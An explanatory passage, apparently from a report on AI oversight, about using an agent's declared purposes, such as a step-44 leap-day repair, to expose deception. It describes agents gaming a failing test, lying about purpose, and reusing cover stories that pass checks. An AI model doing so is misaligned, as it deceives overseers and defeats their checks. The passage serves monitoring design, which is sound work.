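If a developer rewards honest declarations, the confession design suggests keeping that reward separate from the reward for the task. The experiments with hard questions add a complication, because a harness can verify only whether a declaration turned out to be true, while honesty depends on what the agent believed when it wrote the declaration. An agent that sincerely expects its repair to work is honest even if the repair fails. Punishing it would at best teach it to predict better, and might teach it to write vaguer declarations.

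### Declarations that later evidence can contradict

Even an agent that may be lying gives the harness something useful when it declares its purpose before it acts, because later evidence can contradict the declaration. For that, the declaration has to be specific enough to fail. At step 44, the agent might declare:

```json
{
  "step": 44,
  "purpose_of_action": "Correct the leap-day calculation",
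  "files_to_change": ["date_parser.py"],
  "expected_effect": "29 February parses correctly in every leap year"
}
```

The harness can compare the list of files with the actual change as soon as the edit is complete. It can then run the parser on leap years the agent has not seen. An edit that only recognises the failing test's input will fail on them, and anyone will be able to check that the declaration at step 44 is false. Without the declaration, the agent could later say that it had only meant to handle that one date.

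A single failed prediction does not show which of the four situations the agent was in, because agents are often overconfident and a sincere agent may have misunderstood the calendar. An honest mistake becomes a less likely explanation if, across steps, the false declarations nearly always made a forbidden or useless action look acceptable.

Checking a sample of declarations can be enough to expose a long deception. If each false declaration has a 5% chance of exposure, independently of the others, the chance that 40 of them produce at least one exposure is

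1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

That is optimistic if the agent repeats one good cover story, because a story that passes the first check may pass them all. It helps to vary the checks, for example by testing unseen dates at one step and comparing the public interface at another.

This use of declarations depends on evidence arriving in time to test them. The next unseen date will expose a false statement about the parser before anyone publishes the repair. But a false statement about why an agent needs a customer's records may not be exposed until the records have left the company, so the harness has to judge the action itself rather than the stated reason.
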